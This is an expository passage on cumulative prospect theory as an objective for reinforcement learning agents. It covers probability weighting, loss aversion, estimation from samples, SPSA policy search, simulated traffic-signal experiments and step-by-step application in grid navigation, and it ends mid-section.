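# Cumulative prospect theory as an objective for reinforcement learning agents

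## What changes when an agent maximises a CPT-value instead of expected return

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) is a psychological model of how people judge options with uncertain outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed it in *Advances in Prospect Theory* as a revision of their 1979 theory. In their account, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, and give unlikely extreme outcomes more weight than the probabilities warrant.

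An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises the average of its total reward and ignores the spread around that average. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) believed they were the first to combine CPT with reinforcement learning. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, they proposed that an agent acting for people should instead maximise the number that CPT assigns to its total reward, because those people would rank the outcomes that way. This changes the agent's objective but not its environment or rewards.

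### Expected return and expected utility

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment pays out a reward and moves to a next state. The probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and action alone, and the path that led there makes no difference. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, work with episodes of a fixed number of steps $H$, so that the return, the total reward of an episode, is

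$$X=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t .$$

The return $X$ is random because both the environment and the policy involve chance. The standard objective is its expectation $\mathbb{E}(X)$, the average over many episodes.

Suppose an agent can choose between two policies. One returns 2 in every episode, and the other returns 5 in half of the episodes and 0 in the rest. The expected returns are 2 and 2.5, so an agent that maximises expected return chooses the second policy, and it would still do so if the designer added 1,000 to every return or subtracted 1,000 from it.

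Economists have long made agents more careful than those that maximise expected return by applying a utility function $u$ to the outcome before averaging, so that the agent maximises the expected utility $\mathbb{E}(u(X))$. If $u$ flattens as the return grows, the agent values a gamble less than receiving the gamble's average return for certain. Expected utility still weights each outcome by its probability, so a 2% chance of an outcome counts exactly twice as much as a 1% chance.

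Experiments contradict that last feature. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave 72 respondents two hypothetical choices adapted from an example by Maurice Allais. The first was between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing; 82% took the certain sum. The second was between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400; 83% chose the 2,500 gamble. If $u(0)=0$, the majority preference in the first choice implies $0.34\,u(2400)>0.33\,u(2500)$, and the majority preference in the second implies the reverse. No utility function satisfies both inequalities, yet 61% of respondents made this pair of choices. People give one percentage point much more weight when it turns 99% into certainty than when it turns 33% into 34%.

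### The parts of a CPT-value

CPT differs from expected utility in how it defines outcomes as well as in how it treats probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choosing between 500 more for certain and an even chance of 1,000 more, and 84% took the certain 500. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% took the gamble. In both problems the safe option leaves a person with 1,500 and the gamble leaves 1,000 or 2,000. The problems are therefore identical under a utility of final wealth, but most people chose the safe option in the first and the gamble in the second.

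CPT measures outcomes relative to a reference point $x_0$. For a person, this is often the status quo, but it can also be an expectation or an aspiration. Lepel and Barakat give the example of a fall in pain from 7 to 5, which means something different to a patient whose baseline is 5 than to one whose baseline is 3. For an agent, someone has to choose the value of $x_0$, because the Markov decision process doesn't specify it.

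Gains and losses then have utilities of their own:

$$u^+(x)=(x-x_0)^{\alpha}\ \text{ for } x\ge x_0,\qquad u^-(x)=\lambda\,(x_0-x)^{\alpha}\ \text{ for } x\le x_0,$$

and each is zero on the other side of the reference point. Both are positive numbers, and the loss part enters the total with a minus sign. The median estimates of Tversky and Kahneman are $\alpha=0.88$, for gains and losses alike, and $\lambda=2.25$.

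An exponent below 1 means that each additional unit of gain or loss changes the value by less than the one before. With an exponent of 0.88, a gain of 10 is worth 7.59 and a gain of 20 is worth 13.96, less than twice as much. Among gains, this curvature favours the safe option. Among losses, it favours the risky option, because the second 10 lost lowers the value by less than the first, so a larger loss that may not happen looks better than a smaller, certain one.

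The coefficient $\lambda$ expresses loss aversion, and several writers take care to keep it apart from its neighbours. Lepel and Barakat distinguish it from risk aversion, which is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, distinguish it from the fading sensitivity just described. Their basic definition goes back to the 1979 observation that most people dislike an even bet to win or lose the same sum. Write $u$ for the single curve that equals $u^+$ on gains and $-u^-$ on losses. Loss aversion then requires

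$$u(x_0+\delta)+u(x_0-\delta)<0\quad\text{for every }\delta>0 .$$

With the 1992 numbers the left side is $(1-2.25)\,\delta^{0.88}$, which is negative at every stake.

That condition compares a gain and a loss of equal size. Vaidanis and Kountouris also discuss a stricter one, due to Neilson, under which the utility per unit of any gain may not exceed the disutility per unit of any loss, whatever their sizes. The 1992 function meets it only when the loss is less than about 860 times the gain ($2.25^{1/0.12}$). Beyond that ratio, the loss curve is so flat that each unit of the loss counts for less than each unit of the gain. In a gamble that usually brings a small gain and very rarely an enormous loss, $\lambda$ alone therefore gives limited protection, and most of an agent's caution must come from how it weights the small probability.

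Tversky and Kahneman describe that weighing with the function

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}},$$

where the median $\gamma$ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The functions $w^+$ and $w^-$ leave 0 and 1 where they are and distort what lies between:

| Probability | Weight as a gain | Weight as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 0.50 | 0.421 | 0.454 |
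| 0.99 | 0.912 | 0.945 |

A 1% chance of a gain thus counts for about five and a half times its probability, and a 1% chance of a loss for about four times. An agent with these parameters values a 1% chance of winning 100 as highly as a sure 3.7, and would pay up to 2.6 to remove a 1% chance of losing 100. The expected gain or loss is only 1 in each case, so the same agent would buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

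These figures deserve some caution. Tversky and Kahneman describe the function as a reasonable approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and they note that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. An agent that faces rare disasters will often deal with probabilities below 0.05.

Prashanth and colleagues see a practical advantage in inflating small probabilities, because it protects an agent against errors in its model. A stock that pays 10,000 with probability 0.001 has an average gain of 10, so an agent that maximises the average would choose a sure gain of 11 instead. If the true probability is 0.002, the stock's average gain is 20 and the agent has chosen wrongly. With the 1992 parameters, a CPT agent prefers the stock in both cases, since it values even the 0.001 chance as much as a sure gain of about 81. But this only moves the point of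 indifference, and if the sure gain were 82, a small error in the probability would mislead the CPT agent too.

### Why the weights are cumulative

In the 1979 theory the weighting function acts on the probability of each outcome taken singly. In the 1992 theory it acts on the probability of doing at least that well, for gains, or at least that badly, for losses. List the possible outcomes from worst to best as $x_{-m}<\dots<x_{-1}<x_0<x_1<\dots<x_n$, with the reference point in the middle and $p_i$ as the probability of $x_i$. The CPT-value is

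$$\mathbb{C}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i^{+}\,u^+(x_i)-\sum_{i=-m}^{-1}\pi_i^{-}\,u^-(x_i),$$

with the decision weights

$$\pi_i^{+}=w^+(p_i+\dots+p_n)-w^+(p_{i+1}+\dots+p_n),$$

$$\pi_i^{-}=w^-(p_{-m}+\dots+p_i)-w^-(p_{-m}+\dots+p_{i-1}).$$

An empty sum counts as zero, so the best gain has weight $w^+(p_n)$ and the worst loss has weight $w^-(p_{-m})$. The weight of any other gain or loss is the increase in $w^+$ or $w^-$ when its probability is added to the total probability of the more extreme outcomes on its side.

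Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the rule with a die. An even number wins that many dollars and an odd number costs that many. With their median parameters the weights come out as follows:

| Outcome | −5 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Decision weight | 0.231 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.097 | 0.239 |

All six outcomes are equally likely, but the two extremes carry more than half the weight. The gains add 1.64 and the losses subtract 3.08, giving a CPT-value of −1.44, whereas the game's average outcome is +0.50. The weights sum to about 0.87. They need not sum to 1 when a gamble mixes gains and losses, because gains and losses have separate weighting functions.

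An outcome's rank therefore matters as much as its probability. A 1% chance of the best outcome gets a weight of 0.055, while raising the probability of a gain from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.005. With the 1992 parameters, this weighting also reproduces the majority choice in both Allais problems. If the utility of 2,400 is set to 1, the certain sum is worth 1 and the alternative 0.92, while the 33% chance of 2,500 is worth 0.346 and the 34% chance of 2,400 is worth 0.339. The percentage point that raises 99% to certainty has a weight of 0.088, compared with 0.005 for the one between 33% and 34%.

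The return of a long episode may take thousands of values, or a continuum of them, and for this case there is an integral form, which Prashanth and colleagues and Lepel and Barakat both use:

$$\mathbb{C}(X)=\int_0^{\infty} w^+\bigl(P(u^+(X)>z)\bigr)\,dz-\int_0^{\infty} w^-\bigl(P(u^-(X)>z)\bigr)\,dz .$$

The average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve of its probability of exceeding each level $z$. To compute the CPT-value, we apply the weighting function $w^+$ to that curve for the utility of gains, take the area under the result, and subtract the corresponding area for losses. A designer can apply the formula once to the return of the whole episode or separately at every step, and the two choices produce different agents.

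The cumulative form matters because it is consistent with stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if its chance of exceeding every level is at least as high, and for some level higher. Few people would knowingly take the dominated gamble. If $X$ dominates $Y$, then $P(u^+(X)>z)$ is at least $P(u^+(Y)>z)$ for every $z$. An increasing $w^+$ preserves this inequality, so the gains integral is at least as large for $X$ as for $Y$. The losses integral is no larger for $X$, and it is subtracted, so the CPT-value of $X$ is at least that of $Y$.

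Weights on single probabilities fail the same test. With the 0.61 curve, a 2% chance of 10 is worth 0.615, while a gamble that gives 10 with probability 1% and 9.90 with probability 1% is worth 0.835. The first gamble dominates the second, but the second gets the higher value because two separate 1% chances receive more total weight than one 2% chance. Cumulative weights put the values in the right order, at 0.615 and 0.613. Kahneman and Tversky had already proved that, in general, only a linear weighting function avoids this violation as the two prizes approach each other. They avoided the problem by assuming that people notice and discard dominated options before evaluating any gambles.

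An algorithm has no such editing phase unless a programmer writes one, and its returns are much finer-grained than the gambles in a questionnaire. A return with a hundred possible positive values at 1% each would get a total weight of 5.5 under the single-probability rule. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that, with the repair, the 1992 theory can no longer explain why people sometimes choose a dominated option when the dominance is hard to see.

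### Three gambles with the 1992 parameters

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, fitting the functions to each student separately and reporting the medians. In three one-hour sessions, the students chose between gambles and series of sure amounts. Of the gambles, 28 involved gains and 28 involved losses. The medians may not describe other people well, but most of the literature on CPT agents starts from them. For probabilities of one half or more, 88% of the choices among gains were risk-averse and 87% of those among losses were risk-seeking. For probabilities of a tenth or less, the pattern reversed, with 78% of the choices among gains risk-seeking and 80% of those among losses risk-averse.

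Suppose the agent again chooses between a sure return of 2 and an even gamble on 5 or 0, with the reference point at 0. The sure return has a utility of $2^{0.88}=1.84$, and a return of 5 has a utility of $5^{0.88}=4.12$. An expected-utility agent with the same curve would multiply 4.12 by 0.5, value the gamble at 2.06 and take it. The CPT agent multiplies by 0.421 instead, values the gamble at 1.73 and takes the sure return. It rejects the gamble because it gives the even chance a weight below 0.5, since the curvature of utility alone is not enough to change the choice.

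If the amounts are losses instead, the agent chooses between a sure loss of 2 and an even chance of losing 5 or nothing. The sure loss is worth $-2.25\times1.84=-4.14$ and the gamble $-2.25\times0.454\times4.12=-4.21$, so the agent again takes the safe option.

This result may seem to conflict with what Kahneman and Tversky called the reflection effect, people's tendency to avoid risk among gains and seek it among losses. In one of their problems, 80% of respondents preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 92% preferred the gamble when the same sums were losses. Loss aversion doesn't explain the agent's choice, because when every outcome is a loss, $\lambda$ multiplies both options and cancels out of the comparison. With equal exponents, the loss problem differs from the gain problem only in the weight of an even chance, which is 0.454 for losses and 0.421 for gains. If the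 sure amount is 2, the agent takes a sure gain whenever the other prize is below 5.35, but it gambles among losses only when the possible loss is below 4.91. When the other amount is 5, the agent therefore chooses the sure option for both gains and losses.

Outside the gap, the agent avoids risk among gains and seeks it among losses. Prashanth and colleagues use the example of 500 for certain against an even chance of 1,000 or nothing, which have the same average. The sure gain has a CPT-value of 237 and the gamble 184, so the agent takes the sure gain. When the amounts are losses, the values are −534 and −446, and the agent gambles. The parameters also reproduce the majority choices for both gains and losses in the problem with 3,000 and 4,000. Tversky and Kahneman had warned, however, that their theory does not imply perfect reflection, so a designer cannot assume that an agent will take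 risks among losses just because it maximises a CPT-value.

The reference point can affect the agent's choice more than the sign of the outcomes does. In the original choice between a sure 2 and an even chance of 5 or 0, suppose the reference point is 5, as if the agent had come to expect that amount. The sure option is now a loss of 3, worth −5.92, and the gamble is an even chance of losing 5, worth −4.21, so the agent gambles. The rewards are unchanged, so the shift would not affect the standard agent.

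Loss aversion matters most when a gamble can end in either a gain or a loss relative to the reference point. For example, suppose an agent can either do nothing or accept an even chance of winning 15 or losing 10. The gamble's average return is +2.5. The gain contributes $0.421\times15^{0.88}=4.56$ and the loss $0.454\times2.25\times10^{0.88}=7.75$, so the CPT-value is −3.19 and the agent declines. If only $\lambda$ were changed, to 1, the value would be +1.12 and the agent would accept. It declines for any $\lambda$ above about 1.32. Probability weighting has very little effect here, since the value would be −3.11 with undistorted probabilities.

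An agent with the median parameters would accept an even chance of losing 10 only if it could win about 27, or 2.7 times the loss. The median student required about twice the loss, asking for 101 dollars to offset an even chance of losing 50 and 202 to offset 100. The agent is therefore rather more averse to mixed gambles than the median student was.

### The average, CVaR and coherence

The CPT-value equals the expected return $\mathbb{E}(X)$ when the reference point is 0, the utility functions leave the sizes of gains and losses unchanged, and both weighting functions are $w(p)=p$. If the weighting functions are $w(p)=p$ but the utilities stay curved, the CPT-value is an expected utility with a kink at the reference point.

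Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the most common way to make a learning agent cautious, and the same formula yields it. CVaR is the average outcome within the worst fraction $a$ of cases, say the worst 5%. To obtain it, keep the utilities at face value and choose

$$w^+(p)=\max\Bigl(0,\frac{p-(1-a)}{a}\Bigr),\qquad w^-(p)=\min\Bigl(1,\frac{p}{a}\Bigr).$$

The better part of the distribution then receives no weight, and the worst cases receive $1/a$ times their probability. Tversky and Kahneman require strictly increasing weighting functions, and those for CVaR have flat stretches, so CVaR is a limiting case under their definition. It is an ordinary member of the family under Lepel and Barakat's definition, which requires only that the functions never decrease. Lepel and Barakat describe the weighting functions for such measures as discontinuous, but those for CVaR in the form above are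 continuous, and only their slope jumps.

A CVaR agent behaves quite unlike a person with the 1992 parameters. With $a$ at one half, the gamble on 5 or 0 is worth 0 and its mirror image among losses is worth −5, so the agent prefers a sure 2 to the first and a sure loss of 2 to the second. It never prefers a gamble to receiving that gamble's average for certain, on either side of the reference point, and it gives no weight to a small chance of a large prize. Its two weighting functions satisfy $w^-(p)=1-w^+(1-p)$, as do those of every distortion risk measure, the wider class of objectives that distort a single cumulative distribution. Lepel and Barakat point out that under such a measure, the weight on rare large losses determines how the agent treats large gains.

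CPT drops the equation that ties the weights for gains to the weights for losses, and the 1992 data support this decision. For an even chance, the equation requires one weight to be above one half whenever the other is below it. The estimates put both weights below one half for all 25 students.

Unlike CVaR, the CPT-value is not coherent. Financial mathematicians call a risk measure coherent if it meets four conditions, stated here in terms of value rather than risk. A position that is better in every case must not have a lower value. Adding a sure amount to a position must raise its value by that amount. Doubling a position must double its value. Two positions held together must be worth at least the sum of their separate values, so that diversifying never reduces total value.

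The CPT-value satisfies the condition about better positions, by the dominance argument. It fails the condition about sure amounts, because a sure 10 is worth 7.59. The comparison could instead use the sure amount that the agent finds as good as the gamble. Doubling every outcome then doubles this amount, and Tversky and Kahneman chose power functions because their data roughly showed this proportionality. The condition about sure amounts still fails, however. The gamble on +15 or −10 is as good as a sure loss of 1.49, and adding 10 to both outcomes makes it as good as a sure gain of 9.34, a rise of 10.83 rather than 10.

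The CPT-value fails the diversification condition for coherence, whatever units it is measured in. Suppose two lottery tickets each pay 100 with probability 1% and never win together. Each ticket alone is worth a sure 3.7, so valued separately they total about 7.4. Together they offer a 2% chance of 100, which is worth only 5.8. The condition also fails with linear utilities, which give 11.1 separately and 8.1 together. Overweighting small probabilities of gain is enough to violate it, and CPT was designed to describe that overweighting, among other regularities. Tversky and Kahneman present CPT as a descriptive theory, not a normative one, so coherence was never among their aims. A designer who makes an agent maximise the CPT-value also accepts this incoherence.

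## Traffic signals: optimising the CPT-value of drivers' delays

To maximise a CPT-value, an agent has to estimate it from experience and find out which policy changes would raise it. Prashanth and colleagues proposed methods for both tasks in a 2015 preprint, tested them on simulated traffic lights, and presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2016. *Stochastic Optimization in a Cumulative Prospect Theory Framework* (Jie, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) is an extended version with a new experiment.

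Jie and colleagues want a designer to produce outcomes "maximally aligned with the preferences of one or possibly multiple humans", and they use city traffic as their running example. Alignment here means only choosing the policy whose outcomes have the highest CPT-value under utility and weighting functions that the designer takes as given.

Lin's 2013 doctoral thesis at the University of Maryland had already put a CPT-based measure into Markov decision processes. Lin assumed a known model of the environment and nested the measure from one step to the next. Prashanth and colleagues need only samples, and they apply the CPT-value once, to the outcome as a whole. But they lose the Bellman equation, the recursion that ordinary reinforcement learning uses to compute a state's value from the values of the states that follow it.

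### Estimating a CPT-value from samples

An agent can estimate its expected return by running $n$ episodes and averaging their returns. A CPT-value is harder to estimate because the weight of each return depends on its rank among the others. Prashanth and colleagues therefore use the empirical distribution of the sampled returns in place of the true distribution.

The procedure starts by sorting the sampled returns from worst to best, $X_{[1]}\le\dots\le X_{[n]}$. Each sample has probability $1/n$. A gain of rank $i$ has $n-i$ samples above it, so its weight is the increase in $w^+$ between $(n-i)/n$ and $(n-i+1)/n$. Losses work the same way, counting from the bottom. In the indexing that Jie and colleagues use, the estimate is

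$$\widehat{\mathbb{C}}_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}u^+(X_{[i]})\Bigl[w^+\bigl(\tfrac{n+1-i}{n}\bigr)-w^+\bigl(\tfrac{n-i}{n}\bigr)\Bigr]-\sum_{i=1}^{n}u^-(X_{[i]})\Bigl[w^-\bigl(\tfrac{i}{n}\bigr)-w^-\bigl(\tfrac{i-1}{n}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Suppose that a new signal plan changes five drivers' delays, and count the seconds saved as gains. With the 1992 parameters, the calculation looks like this:

| Seconds saved | −40 | −10 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
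|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.257 | 0.135 | 0.104 | 0.109 | 0.261 |
| Contribution | −14.86 | −2.30 | 0.43 | 1.53 | 5.20 |

The plan saves one second per driver on average, but its estimated CPT-value is −10.0, mostly because of the driver who lost 40 seconds.

Unlike an ordinary mean, this estimate is biased. For example, a gain that occurs in 1% of episodes has a true weight of 0.055. In 37% of batches of 100 episodes, the gain never occurs and the estimated weight is zero. In others it occurs twice or more, but the curve flattens so quickly that these overestimates don't make up for the zeros. Over many batches, the estimated weight averages 0.044, about a fifth too low. The observed frequency averages exactly 1%, so an agent that maximises the expected return does not have this problem.

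### Why human-like weights may need more samples

The bias and the random error both shrink as the sample grows, at a speed that depends on how steep the weighting function is. Prashanth and colleagues assume that there are constants $H$ and $\alpha\le 1$ with

$$|w(p)-w(q)|\le H\,|p-q|^{\alpha}\quad\text{for all } p,q .$$

This $\alpha$ is a property of the weighting function and is unrelated to the exponent of the utility function. With $\alpha=1$, the slope of $w$ has an upper limit. The 1992 curve for gains has $\alpha=0.61$ because it behaves like $p^{0.61}$ near zero, where its slope grows without limit. An error of 0.0001 in a very small probability can therefore shift the weight by 0.0036.

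With $n$ samples, the largest gap between the observed and true cumulative probabilities is on the order of $n^{-1/2}$. The weighting function can turn this gap into an error on the order of $n^{-\alpha/2}$ in the CPT-value, so an agent needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2/\alpha}$ samples to guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$. Halving the error takes 4 times as many samples when $\alpha=1$, but $2^{2/0.61}$, or about 9.7, times as many when $\alpha=0.61$. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many samples when $\alpha=1$ and about 1,900 times as many when $\alpha=0.61$.

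Jie and colleagues also prove that no estimator can beat this rate across all weighting functions with a given $\alpha$. But the hard cases in their proof involve probabilities near one half, where their example curve is infinitely steep. The 1992 curves are infinitely steep only at 0 and 1, where observed frequencies vary much less from sample to sample. The factor of 9.7 required by the guarantee is therefore probably too pessimistic for the weighting functions people actually use. Jie and colleagues recover the usual order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for returns with a finite number of possible values, although the constant grows with the number of values and the local steepness of $w$.

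Returns without an upper bound can cause a worse problem, because their CPT-value may be infinite even when their average is finite. Jie and colleagues describe a quantity that exceeds any level $z\ge 1$ with probability $1/z^2$. Its average is 2, but with the weighting function $w(p)=p^{1/3}$ its CPT-value is infinite. A designer who inflates small probabilities this strongly has to check that the CPT-value is finite.

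### Searching for a better policy

Suppose that a vector $\theta$ of $d$ parameters determines the policy. To estimate how the CPT-value changes with $\theta$, Prashanth and colleagues use simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Spall introduced in 1992. SPSA changes all the parameters at once, so each update takes two batches of simulations whatever the value of $d$, compared with $2d$ batches if the parameters were changed one at a time.

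At each iteration the algorithm tosses a coin for every parameter and records $\Delta_i=+1$ or $-1$. It runs one batch with the parameters at $\theta+\delta\Delta$ and another at $\theta-\delta\Delta$, where $\delta$ is a small positive number, and estimates the CPT-value of each. The estimated slope for parameter $i$ is

$$\widehat{\nabla}_i=\frac{\widehat{\mathbb{C}}(\theta+\delta\Delta)-\widehat{\mathbb{C}}(\theta-\delta\Delta)}{2\delta\,\Delta_i}.$$

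The algorithm then moves each parameter a small step along its estimated slope and resets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit.

A single difference can provide slope estimates for all parameters because the errors cancel on average. Suppose two parameters have true slopes 3 and 1. If both coins come up $+1$, the difference divided by $2\delta$ is 4, and both estimates are 4. If the coins come up $+1$ and $-1$, the result is 2, and the estimates are 2 and −2. Averaging the two cases gives the true slopes. A single estimate can be far off, but the contributions of the other parameters cancel over many iterations. This takes longer when there are more parameters, which is why Lepel and Barakat later developed a gradient method that scales better.

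An agent that optimises an average can use tiny batches, because their errors are as likely to be positive as negative and cancel over many iterations. The bias in a CPT estimate can instead push the parameters in the same wrong direction every time. The formula also divides the error by $2\delta$, and $\delta$ has to shrink during training for the estimated slope to approach the true one. An error of 0.1 in the difference between two CPT-values shifts the estimated slope by 0.05 when $\delta=1$, and by 0.5 when $\delta=0.1$.

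The batches therefore have to grow. If $m_n$ is the number of samples per batch at iteration $n$, then $m_n^{\alpha/2}\delta_n$ must grow without limit. When the batch size grows like $n^{\nu}$ and $\delta_n$ shrinks like $n^{-\gamma}$, this requires $\gamma<\nu\alpha/2$. (Jie and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round, contradicting their own assumption.) In the traffic experiments $\gamma$ is 0.101, so with $\alpha=0.61$ the batches should grow faster than $n^{0.33}$ and reach nearly six times their original size by iteration 200. The experiments used simulations of constant length, so the convergence theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

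Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a policy that no small change can improve, or one at the edge of the permitted range. To search for a global optimum, Jie and colleagues offer a second algorithm, which they did not use for the traffic lights. It draws many candidate policies, estimates the CPT-value of each, and concentrates later draws around the best.

One of the conference's reviewers thought Prashanth and colleagues should hardly call this reinforcement learning. SPSA tries a parameter vector and observes random outcomes, and it would work the same way if the policy made only one decision. The objection describes the algorithm fairly, but this generality is useful because the method can optimise the CPT-value of any outcome that a designer can simulate, including outcomes that are not sums of rewards.

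### The traffic experiment of 2016

Drivers' delays are an outcome of this kind. The agent controls the traffic lights of a simulated road network. It observes the queue in each lane, the time since each light turned red and the delays so far, then chooses which lights to turn green together. The policy gives each combination of green lights a probability that depends on a weighted sum of traffic features, and SPSA adjusts the weights.

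For each route through the network, the reference point is the delay under fixed-time signals, which change on a set schedule. A shorter delay is a gain and a longer one a loss. The estimator's samples are the delays of individual drivers on the route, not the returns of separate episodes. The theory requires independent samples, but these are not independent because drivers in the same queue hold each other up.

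Prashanth and colleagues trained three policies with the same algorithm but different objectives: the average delay, the utility of the delay without probability weighting, and the full CPT-value with the 1992 parameters. Training took 200 iterations, each with two simulations of 500 steps. They fixed each policy, ran 100 test simulations of 1,000 steps and computed the CPT-value of every run. The fixed-time signals scored −46.14 on the same measure. Their score is negative even though they supply the reference point, presumably because individual delays vary around it and losses count for more than equal gains.

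The policy trained on the CPT-value scored highest, followed by utility only and then average delay. The conference slides of Prashanth and colleagues give an idea of the distances:

| Training objective | Approximate range of CPT-values in the test runs |
|---|---|
| Average delay | −336 to −156 |
| Utility without weighting | −188 to −76 |
| Full CPT-value | −43 to 47 |

Even the worst run of the CPT policy beat the best run of either rival. However, the policies were compared on CPT-value, which the CPT policy was trained to optimise. Another reviewer called the result unsurprising because the rivals were trained on different objectives. The experiment does show that SPSA can raise a CPT-value despite noisy and biased estimates.

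It is less clear what this result shows about the rivals. Both scored well below the fixed-time signals, and Prashanth and colleagues do not report whether training on average delay reduced it. If 200 short iterations were too few to do so, part of the gap reflects unfinished training rather than a difference between the objectives. The 100 test runs do not resolve this, because they all evaluate one trained policy per objective, and a second training run with different random choices might have produced a different policy.

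Nobody asked drivers which signals they preferred, so the claim that the CPT policy serves them better depends entirely on the assumption that CPT, with parameters from students' choices about money, describes how drivers feel about lost time. Prashanth and colleagues point out that an earlier study of route choice had used the same parameters. One reviewer still asked where a designer should get the parameters and what would justify any particular setting. In their slides, Prashanth and colleagues list a crowdsourcing experiment to validate CPT, and robustness to unknown parameters, as future work.

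### What changed in the 2018 version

Jie and colleagues repeated the experiment with much longer training, of 500 iterations with simulations of 5,000 steps, each of which yields about 4,000 individual delays. The network has one junction and twelve routes. They dropped the utility-only rival and, this time, also reported the average delay. The results are averages over ten simulations:

| Training objective | Average delay | CPT-value |
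|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 111.67 | 53.31 |
| CPT-value | 116.21 | 59.91 |

Each policy now does best on its own objective. The gap in CPT-value has shrunk to 6.6, and the policy trained on average delay scores far above zero. The set-ups differ too much to compare these results directly with those from 2016, but the change makes it seem more likely that the competing policies in 2016 had not finished learning.

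The trade-off is also easier to judge. Drivers wait about 4% longer on average under the CPT policy but are less likely to get stuck for a very long time. On one route, the histogram of delays extends to about 525 after training on the average and to only about 155 after training on the CPT-value. Many drivers would probably accept that trade-off. But any risk-averse objective should favour a short tail, and Jie and colleagues did not include a baseline trained on CVaR. They also left out the utility-only baseline, so we can't tell whether the shorter tail comes from loss aversion or from probability weighting.

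Jie and colleagues confined each parameter to the interval from 0.1 to 1.0, but under their formula $\delta$ starts at 1.9 and is still about 1.0 at iteration 500. Each update thus compared two policies further apart than the whole permitted range, which gives only a crude estimate of the local slope.

Jie and colleagues add a numerical example to show that the best choice by CPT-value can differ radically from the best by average. They compare normal distributions. One with mean 2.5 and spread 2 has the higher average, but one with mean 0.5 and spread 6 has the higher CPT-value, 2.65 against 2.37. But for this example they set $\lambda$ to 0.25, so a loss counts for a quarter of an equal gain. If the spread is a standard deviation, then with the 1992 value of 2.25 the wide distribution would have a CPT-value of about −2.3 and the narrow one about 1.5, so the narrow one would be better by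 both measures.

### Adding up the drivers

CPT describes one person's choices, but a traffic light serves thousands of people. If $B_i$ is the delay on route $i$ under fixed-time signals, $X_i$ the delay under the new policy and $\mu_i$ the route's share of all drivers, the agent maximises

$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\mathbb{C}(B_i-X_i).$$

Jie and colleagues explain that each CPT-value captures the satisfaction of drivers on a route and that they aim to maximise average satisfaction. They give no further argument for this choice, although it determines whose delays matter.

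Adding drivers' CPT-values assumes that these values are comparable between people. Doubling all of one driver's utilities would not change that driver's choices, so choices alone can't determine how much weight the driver should get. The experiment avoids this problem by giving everyone the same functions. With individual parameters, the designer would have to decide whether a driver with a high $\lambda$ should have more influence on the signals than one who is less bothered by delays.

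The sum also doesn't account for how satisfaction is spread over the routes. Two equally busy routes with values of 60 and 0 count the same as two with 30 each. Because each route has its own reference point, a long delay may not count as a loss on a route where the fixed-time signals already caused long delays.

The agent weights probabilities within each route before averaging across routes, so its objective depends on how delays are distributed across routes. Suppose that a policy delays 1% of all drivers by 100 seconds beyond their reference point and leaves everyone else at theirs. If the delay can hit anyone, each driver faces a 1% risk, which the weighting function inflates to about 4%, and the overall CPT-value is −5.1. If the delay always falls on one small route that carries 1% of the traffic, those drivers are certain to be delayed, so there is no small probability to inflate and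 the overall CPT-value is only −1.3. The agent therefore strongly prefers to delay the same drivers every day, even though the number of people delayed and the time they lose are the same in both cases.

This follows from adding up CPT-values, and CPT gives no reason for or against doing so. A designer could pool all drivers' delays before weighting them, which would remove the difference between the two cases, or could limit the loss on any single route. One reviewer suggested using CPT for driving directions that follow the individual user's preferences, which would avoid aggregation. Traffic-light control can't avoid it, because everyone at the junction gets the same signals.

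## Grid navigation: applying CPT at every step

Prashanth and colleagues applied the CPT-value once, to the whole outcome of a policy, whereas Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021) apply it at every step in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*. They report that their agents cross a grid with obstacles much as a person would. Even with the same utility and weighting functions, the two designs can assign different values to the same gamble.

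### One gamble, two values

Suppose an agent enters a draw with a 10% chance of success, and success admits it to a second draw with a 10% chance of winning 100. The average winnings are 1. Assume linear utility and the 1992 weighting function for gains. A whole-return objective treats the two draws as a single 1% chance of 100, which has a weight of 0.055 and is worth 5.5. A step-by-step objective works backwards from the second draw. Its 10% chance of 100 has a weight of 0.186, so reaching that draw is worth 18.6. The first draw is then a 10% chance of 18.6, which is worth 3.5.

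The gap grows with the number of steps. Here is the same 1% chance of 100, split into equally likely stages that the agent must all pass:

| Stages | Chance of passing each stage | Step-by-step value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 10% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 32% | 1.1 |
| 8 | 56% | 0.2 |

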